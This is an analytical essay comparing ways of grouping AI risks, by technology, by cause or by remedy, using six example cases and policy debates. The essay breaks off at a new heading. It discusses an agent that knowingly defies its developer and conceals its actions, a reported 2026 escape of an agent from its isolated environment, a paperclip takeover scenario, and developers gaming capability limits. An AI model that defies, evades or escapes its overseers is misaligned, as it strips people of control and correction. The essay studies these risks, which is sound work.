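# Grouping AI Risks by Technology, by Cause or by Remedy

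## Why risks are grouped, and three ways to do it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can lead to harm in many ways. A model that screens job applications may reject people because of their sex or race. Someone may use a chatbot to help plan an attack. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may do something its developer forbade. Researchers and officials call each of these a risk, meaning a possible harm considered with its likelihood and severity. Universities, companies and governments have published many taxonomies that sort AI risks into named categories, and these taxonomies differ in what they sort by.

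If two people set out to make the same dangerous pathogen and only one of them uses an AI model, a list of AI risks will include only that person's case. An official working from a list of biological risks will find both cases there, and may well treat them as a single problem, since the same vaccine would protect against either.

### What categories are for

People group risks because they cannot deal with thousands of them one at a time. Ranking 30 risks by comparing every pair takes 435 comparisons, and ranking 1,000 takes 499,500. A committee of the National Research Council (2009), advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how to rank the products it regulates, put the workable number of categories at roughly 15 to 30.

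Categories also let people reason from the few risks they have studied to the many they have not. *Unfinished Business* (1987), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report comparing the country's environmental problems, estimated that pesticide residues on food caused about 6,000 cancers a year. EPA staff had suitable data on seven cancer-causing pesticides and extrapolated from those to some 200 suspected ones. The estimate is reliable only if the seven resemble the rest.

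Once risks are grouped, the categories shape other decisions. Funders divide research money by category, and governments assign officials the same way. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, described the EPA as organised around the media and substances it regulates, such as air, water, pesticides and hazardous wastes. When legislators write a law for one category, the officials who carry it out look mainly at that category. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) found that each of the agency's offices attended to the problems in its own statute, and that generally no one asked which problems were worse. GAO suggested in testimony that a single environmental statute might make it easier to set priorities.

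Risks don't come with one natural set of divisions. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that defining the categories requires value choices, and that these choices can have important effects on the resulting ranking. Suppose a ministry ranks risks by expected deaths, and road accidents come first. If someone then splits road accidents into those that kill drivers, passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, each of the four may rank below house fires, though nobody is any safer. Accident data can't settle whether to split the category, because that depends on what somebody thinks is worth seeing separately. They might want to see cyclists' deaths separately, for example, because cyclists put others in less danger. Experiments on how people divide money among options have found a similar effect. Konisky reports that differences in design among many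 risk-ranking projects had "a profound impact" on their health rankings, though design covers more than the choice of categories.

Morgan and colleagues advise starting with either environmental loadings or initiating events. Environmental loadings are the quantities of a substance that people release into air, water or soil. An initiating event is whatever starts the chain that ends in harm, such as a valve failing or a lorry overturning. The resulting categories will usually need adjusting for other considerations, so they recommend trying several schemes and taking elements from each. They would also like whole rankings to be repeated under different categories, but they doubt that agencies have the money or patience for this and suggest that other groups in society might do it instead. Repeating the rankings deserves more attention than it probably gets, because if a risk comes near the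 top under every scheme, the choice of scheme is unlikely to be the reason.

### The EPA's 1987 ranking

*Unfinished Business* is a useful precedent because it describes its categories frankly. About 75 EPA managers and experts spent roughly nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They worked in four groups, each of which ranked the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, or "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials.

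The EPA's 31 problems generally corresponded to its existing programmes or statutes, Morgenstern (1987) wrote in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. He directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, which published the study. He acknowledged that his colleagues could have divided the problems by pollutant, route of exposure, type of source or medium. They divided them by programme because the agency sets its priorities that way.

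The list was divided largely, but not entirely, along the lines of the EPA's programmes. It included indoor air pollution, over which the EPA had no clear statutory authority, and consumer products, which were mainly another agency's responsibility. The EPA had only limited regulatory programmes for four of the six problems that the cancer group put in its top class.

There was a good reason to build the list from laws and programmes, but doing so caused several difficulties. The Science Advisory Board complained that the list mixed pollutants (contaminants in drinking water), sources (mining waste) and the people exposed (workers), with no consistent basis for comparing them. Some harms also fitted under two headings. Morgenstern's example is liquid that seeps from a hazardous waste site into groundwater that people drink, which could be classed as a waste problem, a drinking water problem,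 or both. To avoid counting the same cancers twice, the cancer group left two of the 31 problems unranked: discharges to wetlands, and discharges to estuaries and coastal waters. The list could also omit problems that no law or programme covered. The board gave two examples that it considered very serious, loss of habitat and the decline in genetic diversity.

The cancer group also reported that the boundary drawn round each problem "strongly influenced its ranking". In its example, hazardous air pollutants ranked 6th, while "criteria" air pollutants, a short list of common ones such as ozone and lead, ranked 22nd. Some fine particles and volatile organic compounds cause cancer, and the EPA controlled both through its rules on criteria pollutants, but the group counted the resulting cancers under hazardous pollutants. If it had counted them under criteria pollutants, that category would have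 ranked considerably higher, with no change in the pollution itself.

The exercise revealed large mismatches between risk and effort. Indoor radon ranked high but got little attention, while hazardous waste sites ranked medium or low but got a great deal. But the staff had deliberately ignored how controllable each risk was, so the agency could not use their ranking alone to decide where to spend. The National Research Council recounts that the Science Advisory Board expected a ranking of risks to differ from a ranking of actions against them. A large risk may have only expensive or doubtful remedies, while a small risk may have a cheap and certain one.

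### Technology, cause and remedy

The same events can be grouped in several ways. Lundberg and Willis (2015), in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, note that one US department groups its risks by target in one programme, by city in another, by economic sector in a third and by hazard in its strategic reviews. AI risks are mostly grouped by technology, by cause or by remedy.

Grouping by technology puts risks together because they all involve the same kind of system, in this case AI. It needs the least analysis of the three, because the only question is whether an AI system was involved.

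Grouping by cause puts together risks that lead to harm through the same causal steps, whatever the technology. Writers on AI have named several such routes. In misuse, a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system, against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Structural risk arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, so changing any one actor would not prevent the harm.

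Grouping by remedy puts together risks that the same measures would reduce. A remedy, often called a mitigation, is any measure that lowers a risk's likelihood or severity. Klinke and Renn (1999) came close to this approach for hazards in general, but they sorted risks by their character and attached remedies afterwards. They defined six classes, according to which extreme qualities a risk had, and developed separate management strategies for each class. For natural disasters, they distinguished ordinary avoidance and reduction of risk, precaution and warning systems where uncertainty is high, and ways of handling conflict where experts and social groups disagree.

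Six cases, labelled A to F, illustrate the differences. The remedies in the table are examples, and most cases have others.

| Case | By technology | By cause | By remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A person uses an AI model to help make a pathogen | AI | A person's deliberate act (misuse) | Checks on DNA orders, vaccines (shared with B); model refusals (A only) |
| B. A person makes the same pathogen without AI | Not AI | A person's deliberate act | Checks on DNA orders, vaccines (shared with A) |
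| C. An AI agent knowingly acts against its developer's intent | AI | The system's own act (misalignment) | Monitoring the agent, limiting its access |
| D. An AI system running a power grid makes an error and causes an outage | AI | Unintended failure | Manual override, spare capacity |
| E. Companies release unsafe systems because their rivals will | AI | Competition (structural risk) | Rules that bind all the companies at once |
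| F. A hiring model discriminates | AI | Unintended failure | Audits of hiring decisions, discrimination law |

Grouping by technology separates A from B, because B involves no AI. Grouping by cause puts them together, and so does grouping by some remedies. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can stop either person, and a vaccine works whoever made the germ. But training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does nothing about B.

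A and C, by contrast, both involve AI, so sorting by technology groups them together, but their causes differ. In A, a person intends harm and uses the model to help cause it, while in C nobody needs to intend harm. An investigator would look for a culprit in A and examine how the developer trained the agent in C.

Sorting by cause puts D and F in the same cell because nobody intends either outcome, but they need different remedies. Spare generating capacity would help with only one of them, and an audit of hiring decisions only with the other. One could split the cell, separating a single wrong output from a bias that the model learned from past hiring decisions. Causes can nearly always be split further, so anyone who sorts by cause has to decide where to stop.

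E is awkward for a different reason. A company that releases an unsafe system under pressure from its rivals has not yet hurt anybody. The harm comes later and looks like A, C, D or F. E therefore overlaps with those cases, much as seepage from a waste site overlapped with drinking water in the EPA's list.

### Judging a grouping

Six cases can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and the cases alone don't determine which to use. Morgan and colleagues, quoted by the National Research Council, say that categories for ranking risks should be exhaustive, mutually exclusive and homogeneous. Adapted for purposes beyond ranking, these criteria test whether a group's members are alike in what matters to the decision, whether different people can apply the boundaries consistently, and whether any important risk is left out.

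Likeness is the hardest of these to define, because it depends on who is making the decision. For a health ministry buying vaccines, A and B are nearly identical. An AI developer deciding which requests its model should refuse can affect only A. Lundberg and Willis conclude that no way of categorising risks is universally correct, and that people should match the categories to their purpose and to the organisation using them. That seems right, but organisations tend to fit the categories to themselves and neglect the purpose. When the National Research Council committee asked for product categories in 2009, the FDA supplied 28 that mainly mirrored its own structure and legal powers, including "vaccines" and "patient cables and lead wires". The committee objected that categories at such different levels of detail could obscure the value of the ranking.

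Consistent boundaries matter because people who draw them differently will disagree needlessly. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a method for comparing threats to the United States, traces disagreements over priorities to three sources: different definitions of a hazard's scope, mistaken or incomplete knowledge of its effects, and real differences over how serious those effects are. Only the third kind of disagreement is worth having. C is open to needless disagreement because its definition depends on the word "knowingly". Two engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether an agent defied its developer or made a mistake, and a mistake would make the incident more like D.

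An easy way to make a list of risks cover more is to add a category called "other". The EPA's list had several: other air pollutants, other pesticide risks and other groundwater contamination. But the risks in such a category may have nothing in common except that nobody found a better place for them. Whether a list is complete also depends on what its user is responsible for. A regulator of AI companies can reasonably leave out B, which a minister responsible for pandemics would have to include.

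## Grouping by shared technology

People now use "AI risk" for almost any harm in which an AI system plays a part, but the term originally had a much narrower meaning. Luke Muehlhauser, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defined it in *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". Others later extended it to permanent disasters short of extinction. Even that broader definition would have excluded a power cut (case D) or a biased hiring model (case F).

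Two people writing about the subject online later disagreed over which causes the label covered. One wanted to keep it for accidents with technical causes. He worried that a broader label would group very different problems together and suggest to outsiders that all work on them was equally worthwhile. He also thought people were slower to form strong opinions about a problem once they heard it was technical. The other wanted to include philosophical mistakes, as long as the harm came through AI. If designers gave a system the wrong goal, he saw no point in deciding whether the error was technical or philosophical. He said the label already covered deliberate harm too, since people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Some cases would also fall between the two. For instance, an AI system might persuade its owner of a bad moral argument, and the owner might then order it to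 do something terrible.

The narrow definition groups risks by cause, and the wide one groups them by technology. The man who had proposed the narrow definition mostly accepted the wide one, chiefly because it was closer to how earlier writers had used the words. That is a fair reason to keep a label's existing meaning, but it isn't evidence that the risks under the label have much in common.

### The law of the horse

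Lawyers have already had a version of this argument about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the US appeals judge Easterbrook (1996) objected to treating "cyberspace" as a legal field. His title comes from a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that it offered no course on the law of the horse. Courts decide many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. But Easterbrook thought that any course collecting these cases would be "doomed to be shallow and to miss unifying principles", because the sale of a horse has more in common with other sales than with a kick. He thought even students who planned to enter the horse trade would do better to study property, commercial transactions and torts, the law of injuries for which a victim can sue.

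He therefore advised lawyers to develop a sound law of intellectual property first and then apply it to computer networks. Networks made copying cheaper, but so had movable type and the photocopier, and courts still hadn't settled what people could photocopy. He also distrusted lawyers' predictions about technology, including his own. He wrote that what he knew about cyberspace would be out of date in five years, "if not five months".

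Applying his argument to AI would break up most of the list. The biased hiring model belongs with other discrimination by employers, and the grid failure with other power cuts. The person who makes a pathogen with an AI model (case A) belongs with the person who makes it without one (case B). The agent that knowingly defies its developer (case C) is harder to place. The closest older risk is the disloyal employee, and limiting access helps against both. But a company can't retrain an employee the way it can retrain a model, or run a thousand copies of him to see how often he misbehaves.

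Easterbrook did not entirely follow his own advice. He suggested clearer property rights in internet domain names and a protocol by which each computer file would carry its own terms for copying. He drew both ideas from general principles of property, but he needed to know something about networks to work them out.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that studying cyberspace could teach lawyers something about regulation everywhere. In his account, four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", which means the physical world or, on a network, its software and hardware. He gives the example of a ban on selling pornography to children. The ban works fairly well in shops, because a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. A website at that time could not tell, because it received the same kind of request from everybody. The ban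 had always relied on sellers being able to see their customers, which nobody had needed to think about before. Lessig argued that governments did not have to accept this limitation of websites, because people had designed the network and could design it differently.

AI may also make hiring decisions harder to review, because a tribunal can ask a manager why she turned an applicant down but may learn little by asking a model the same question. Lessig makes a good case for studying a technology closely, but he doesn't show that all the problems it causes belong together. His four constraints (law, norms, markets and architecture) apply just as well to behavior that doesn't involve the technology.

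### Why the same questions keep coming back

Lawyers keep holding conferences about new technologies, which suggests that older fields of law don't fully cover the problems these technologies raise. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) explains this by comparing railways with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Nobody has to decide whether to allow something, or how existing rules treat it, until it is possible. Four kinds of problem can then follow. Lawmakers may need new rules, as they did for the physical dangers of trains. It may be unclear how old rules apply, as when courts had to ask whether an embryo in a laboratory was a person or property. An old rule may cover too much or too little, as when one US court treated a woman's use of donor sperm as adultery. Finally, the reason for a rule may disappear. The law had assumed that a right to cross a neighbour's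 land was personal unless its holder owned property nearby, which made little sense for a railway company.

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sorts the difficulties into three kinds of uncertainty. Application uncertainty is about whether and how existing law applies. Normative uncertainty is about whether the law still achieves its aims. Institutional uncertainty is about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to act. The hiring model could raise all three. It may be unclear whether the duty not to discriminate falls on the employer or on the company that trained the model, whether checks designed for human interviewers will catch the model's bias, and whether a labour inspectorate or an AI regulator should handle the complaint.

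Crootof and Ard think lawyers overlook this repetition, and reinvent the same regulatory answers, because they usually begin by asking what is exceptional about a technology. Crootof and Ard also want officials to choose deliberately between a permissive and a precautionary approach, because that choice determines whether the people who profit from a technology or the people it harms have to campaign for new rules.

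None of this supports treating AI as a category. If the questions recur because people can suddenly do new things, then hiring models belong in a much larger group with railways and IVF, and lawyers should divide that group by the kind of uncertainty. Bennett Moses also warns against overrating the technology. She recounts that journalists used to ask the law professor James Boyle for the "Internet angle" on ordinary crimes. One was a murder in which the killer had lured the victim by email, though nobody would have asked for the telephone angle if the killer had phoned.

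### What AI systems have in common

Unlike horses, which come from many breeders, the most capable AI models come from a small number of companies. Each company can quickly change a model that millions of people use. The same model may answer one customer's questions about biology, run another's software agent and sort a third's job applications, so it could be involved in A, C and F in a single day.

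The way companies train these models strengthens the point. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it gets feedback on its attempts at tasks. Kaplan writes that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic is therefore building dangerous skills and some of the protection against them in one process, and a fault in that process could show up in many uses. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

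AI companies also use the same specialists and the same kinds of chip. An engineer who can inspect trained models can help with an AI agent that disobeys instructions, and with a biased hiring tool if the tool runs on the same kind of model. A government could slow the training of powerful models by restricting advanced chips, without first deciding which harm it feared most.

These are good reasons to treat large general-purpose models as a group, but AI is a much wider category. The program that runs a power grid may be a small one trained on the operator's own records. Its makers, its hardware and the expertise needed to check it may have little to do with the big laboratories. The number of developers of large models may not stay small either. OpenAI, writing on policy in 2026, expected that risky capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories" and that models from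 around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach today's best. A rule for half a dozen companies would then become less effective at addressing case A.

### Pausing development

Grouping risks by technology makes most sense when the remedy acts on the technology as a whole. For example, people who fear engineered pathogens and people who fear disobedient agents could both support a halt on all training of more capable models, without agreeing on which danger is greater. A taxonomy that sorted risks by cause would separate their concerns and might hide that they want the same remedy.

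A pause would still address only the risks on the list that grow as the newest models become more capable. It would stop future models from being more useful to the person in A, though he could go on using existing ones. It would keep the agent in C from becoming more capable. If it bound every company, it would also relieve the pressure in case E, where companies release unsafe systems because their rivals will. It would not change the grid controller or the hiring model. A ban on using AI would remove both, but people would then run the grid and choose the staff, and people also cause power cuts and discriminate.

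Individual companies have tried pausing. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped its isolated environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so "at a real competitive cost". This is case E as a single company experiences it, and it helps explain why OpenAI then asked for rules that everyone would share.

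### Limiting capability

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

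Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would therefore limit the capability itself, whatever the system's motives and whoever was using it. This is a clear example of a remedy aimed at the technology rather than at one cause of harm.

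Such a limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure the week before and published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who conceded that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

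Constantin reports that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since the proposal was presented as a starting point, but a company couldn't yet break the rule, because there is no number to exceed.

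Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and used OpenAI's models to show how much that leaves out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures in the table. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

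| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Three of Anthropic's models showed the same pattern, with scores rising from 130 to 140 at nearly identical loss.

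凤凰网科技 summarises two further objections from Kaplan. Developers could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater danger of models departing from what people intend. If he is right, a remedy meant for the whole technology could reduce some AI risks while making case C more likely.

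Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also worry about gaming. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but would presumably be worse at predicting ordinary text. They note that Pachocki himself had listed as problems that the limit neglects progress outside pretraining and that laboratories are difficult to compare. They think a simple version of the limit, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be good but less good than other ways of slowing down.

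In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much such a limit might achieve, using models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading laboratories' models follow the same pattern, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they do, particularly if a cap led the laboratories to put all their effort into the other stages of training.

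Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability is a better measure of the technology as a whole. The ability to evade monitoring measures one route to harm, the one in case C. OpenAI's first proposed threshold would also depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. So the technology may be the right basis for deciding what to limit, but both companies look to particular causes when deciding how strict the limit should be.

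### What the principle does with the six cases

Grouping by technology puts the defiant agent (C) and the biased hiring model (F) together. An office responsible for both would need some staff who can catch an agent concealing its actions and others who know employment law, and the two groups might have little to discuss. They would have more to discuss if the same general-purpose model were behind both cases, since they could then press the same developer for access. If a recruitment firm had built the hiring tool for itself as a simple program, I can't see what either group would gain from sharing an office.

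The pathogen made without AI (B) falls outside the category, so an AI office would have less reason to pay for checks on DNA orders than for better model refusals.

The line between A and B is also less clear than it looks. If the person in B read an AI-written summary while searching the web, or used laboratory software with a small AI component, then strictly B would involve AI. As AI spreads into ordinary tools, nearly every crime and accident will involve it somewhere, much as Boyle's murderer used email. Legislators face the same problem when they define AI in a statute. Whoever keeps the list will have to ask whether the AI made any difference to the outcome, which requires an account of how the harm came about.

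## Grouping by shared cause

Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid misreads a sensor and disconnects a working line. The neighbouring lines take on its load, overheat and cut out in turn. These steps are the mechanism of the outage, and a tired human operator could have started the same sequence, so grouping by cause puts both outages together.

*Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who defines a mechanism as a set of things and activities organised so that together they do something the parts could not do alone. By this definition, two harms share a mechanism if the same kinds of parts produce both by doing the same kinds of things in the same order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, Craver and two colleagues suggested in 2000 that the philosophy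 of biology be rebuilt around the idea that many scientists organise their work as a search for mechanisms.

Medicine shows why people want to group things by cause. Psychiatrists would have a reason to split the diagnosis of schizophrenia if they found that two different mechanisms produce it, and to merge major and minor depression if they found that a single mechanism produces both. Either change would make what they learned from one patient more likely to hold for the next patient with the same diagnosis. The EPA's pesticide estimate relied on the same kind of similarity.

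In both pathogen cases, A (with AI) and B (without it), somebody wants to hurt people, learns how to make the pathogen, obtains the materials, grows the pathogen and releases it, and it spreads from person to person. Only the source of the knowledge differs. Case C, the disobedient agent, starts instead with the agent's training and the access its developer gave it. The later steps might still match, because an agent that set out to make a pathogen would also need DNA, equipment and probably a person to do the physical work.

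### The last step in the chain

By 2019, people who sorted AI risks by cause mostly used two categories, accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses a system unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. By these definitions, A is misuse, and C is an accident even though the agent knows what it is doing. B is neither, because no AI is involved.

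Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to cover only the last step before the harm, when a person abused the system or the system misbehaved. Policymakers who look only at that step will write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits, but will miss chances to act earlier.

Their best example is a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive,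 who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe causes like this pressure as structural. They explain the difference by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. An attack may not happen if the terrorist loses his motive or his access to a model, and a system may not fail if an engineer takes more care. But in many situations, changing any one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same, because others face the same incentives. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

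AI can also change the structure. If it helped states track one another's missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might strike first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a precedent in the European railways of 1914. On one much-debated account, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start the First World War. An official who grouped risks by technology could easily leave an AI-induced nuclear war off the list, because no AI system would have to malfunction or take part in the fighting.

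Looking at structure also changes which experts to consult. People worried about misuse drew on experts in fields such as biotechnology, and people worried about accidents turned to machine learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted social scientists and historians, since many of them study how wars, segregation and climate change can happen without anyone wanting them.

### Structure as a perspective

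In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author advise against adding structure to the list as a third category. They describe it as a perspective that one can take on any risk. The Uber crash, for instance, involved both bad incentives and some incompetence. If researchers release a language model because they need publications, and someone then uses it to mass-produce lies, incentives and malice have both contributed. Incentives alone can also cause harm, as when competent and well-meaning companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because they could not otherwise keep up with their rivals.

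If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing those incentives would reduce that risk. Case E, the race to release unsafe systems, overlaps with other cases because it describes an incentive that can contribute to them.

The structural perspective can also become too broad to be useful. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sees profound structural implications in the integration of AI across industries, and it is hard to think of an AI harm unrelated to that integration. One person who co-wrote *Clarifications* later lost some enthusiasm for the terms, commenting that sorting risks into accidents, misuse and structure mostly adds confusing abstraction. The important thing is to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence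 and incentives, often all at once.

### Accidents that somebody saw coming

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, attacked the two older categories more fiercely. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Krueger, a machine learning researcher, expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulate it, as he would expect with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. He does not want people to call a resulting disaster an accident, because the word suggests that nobody could have predicted it. He thinks "misuse" is just as misleading, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

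Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing them to be less careful.

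Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, did not see why the word "accident" would excuse anybody. President Carter's commission of inquiry into the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep a distinction he thought Krueger was discarding, between an AI system that kills everyone because the people who switched it on wanted that and one that does so against their wishes. He said newcomers often assume that any warning about AI must be about villains, even after he has told them many times that it isn't. He did agree that the categories of accident and misuse leave gaps. If two countries fought a war with AI systems that did what their generals wanted, and everyone died in the crossfire, Byrnes would not call that an accident or misuse.

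Rob Bensinger classified risks by whether the developers intended the bad outcome, but only if they kept control of the AI. If someone tries to become a dictator using AI and then loses control of it, he argued, the outcome counts as an accident because that person's intentions no longer affect what happens. He also opposed replacing "accident" with a word such as "recklessness". He thought researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was about someone else, and that people would discuss the developers' state of mind when they should be discussing the properties of the AI.

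Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy, and he seems to be right on this point, because two categories cannot show how much a person foresaw. Lawyers have a finer scale, which a comment under *Clarifications* sets out in five steps: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a side effect the person knew might happen), negligence (one the person should have known might happen) and accident (one the person could not have been expected to foresee). The culprit in A intends the harm. The companies in E are reckless if they know that their systems may be unsafe. The builders of the grid controller in D might be reckless, negligent or blameless, depending on what tests they ran and how they responded to the results.

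Bensinger's point about control still holds, because engineers need to know how a system failed whether or not its makers deserve blame. The simplest answer is to record both how the harm happened and how much the people involved foresaw. For C, one would also have to say whose intention counts, since the agent acted knowingly but its developer did not want the result. The causal taxonomy in MIT's AI risk database similarly has separate entries for who acted and whether the harm was intentional.

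### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

People who agree about who caused a catastrophe can still disagree about how it would happen. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive routes from accumulative ones. On a decisive route, a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a system with the goal of making paper clips that kills people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. On an accumulative route, smaller harms from AI weaken society over a long period, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

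Kasirzadeh compares how effects spread through society on the two routes. On the decisive route, the superintelligent system can reach all the important infrastructure, and each of its actions strengthens its position until nobody can restrain it. On the accumulative route, many separate AI systems each affect some part of society, and their effects on politics, markets and security feed into one another.

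Her example is set in 2035. People can hardly tell deepfakes from real events, governments use AI to watch their citizens, trading algorithms destabilize markets, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. None of these problems is catastrophic alone, but together they weaken the world. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and the weakened world can't withstand it.

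Case A is one of several contributors in this scenario. B could enter only as an outside shock, because Kasirzadeh's subject is harm that AI causes. C follows the decisive route if the agent is superintelligent and its disobedience leads directly to catastrophe. If it is an ordinary agent that deletes a company's records, it adds a little to the accumulation. The biased hiring model in F also fits, because unfair bias is among the social risks that Kasirzadeh expects to accumulate.

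Kasirzadeh hopes that this will bring together people who study discrimination and people who study extinction, and it does give them a reason to talk. The evidence is weaker, because the scenario shows that a gradual route is conceivable but not how likely it is or how much biased hiring would add to the danger. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need models of these feedbacks and warning signs that a society is nearing a threshold. Without these, it will be hard to justify leaving any particular social harm off the list.

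### Three parts of a global catastrophe

These schemes all begin with AI, so they barely address B. Other researchers have begun with catastrophes and asked what they have in common. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides each catastrophe into three parts: the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads round the world, and the human failure to prevent or limit it. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, people have failed to deflect it, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the food system fails because the dust blocks sunlight.

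Critical systems are those that people need to survive in anything like their present numbers and condition. They range from cells and organs to ecosystems, food supplies and power networks. A failure can spread through air and water, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm. Prevention can fail because of, for example, one person's poor judgement, an institution's bad incentives or weak international monitoring.

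A and B match on the first two parts. In both, the pathogen attacks the body, copies itself and travels with airline passengers. They differ only in the failures of prevention, because in A the developer's safeguards also failed. Avin and colleagues list "bioengineered pathogen" and "weaponised artificial intelligence" as separate scenarios. A could fit either, but its effects are those of the pathogen.

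C's place depends on what the agent does. If the agent copied itself across the internet and shut down power stations, C would resemble a computer worm. If it released a pathogen, C would match A and B in both the system attacked and the means of spread. D and F would normally be too small to appear.

Avin and colleagues made a table that maps eight scenarios onto critical systems and means of spread, but left failures of prevention for later work. They explain that these failures are hard to add because they split the scenarios into finer ones. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory leak. Of the three parts, only failures of prevention would separate these two pandemics.

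### Types of vulnerability

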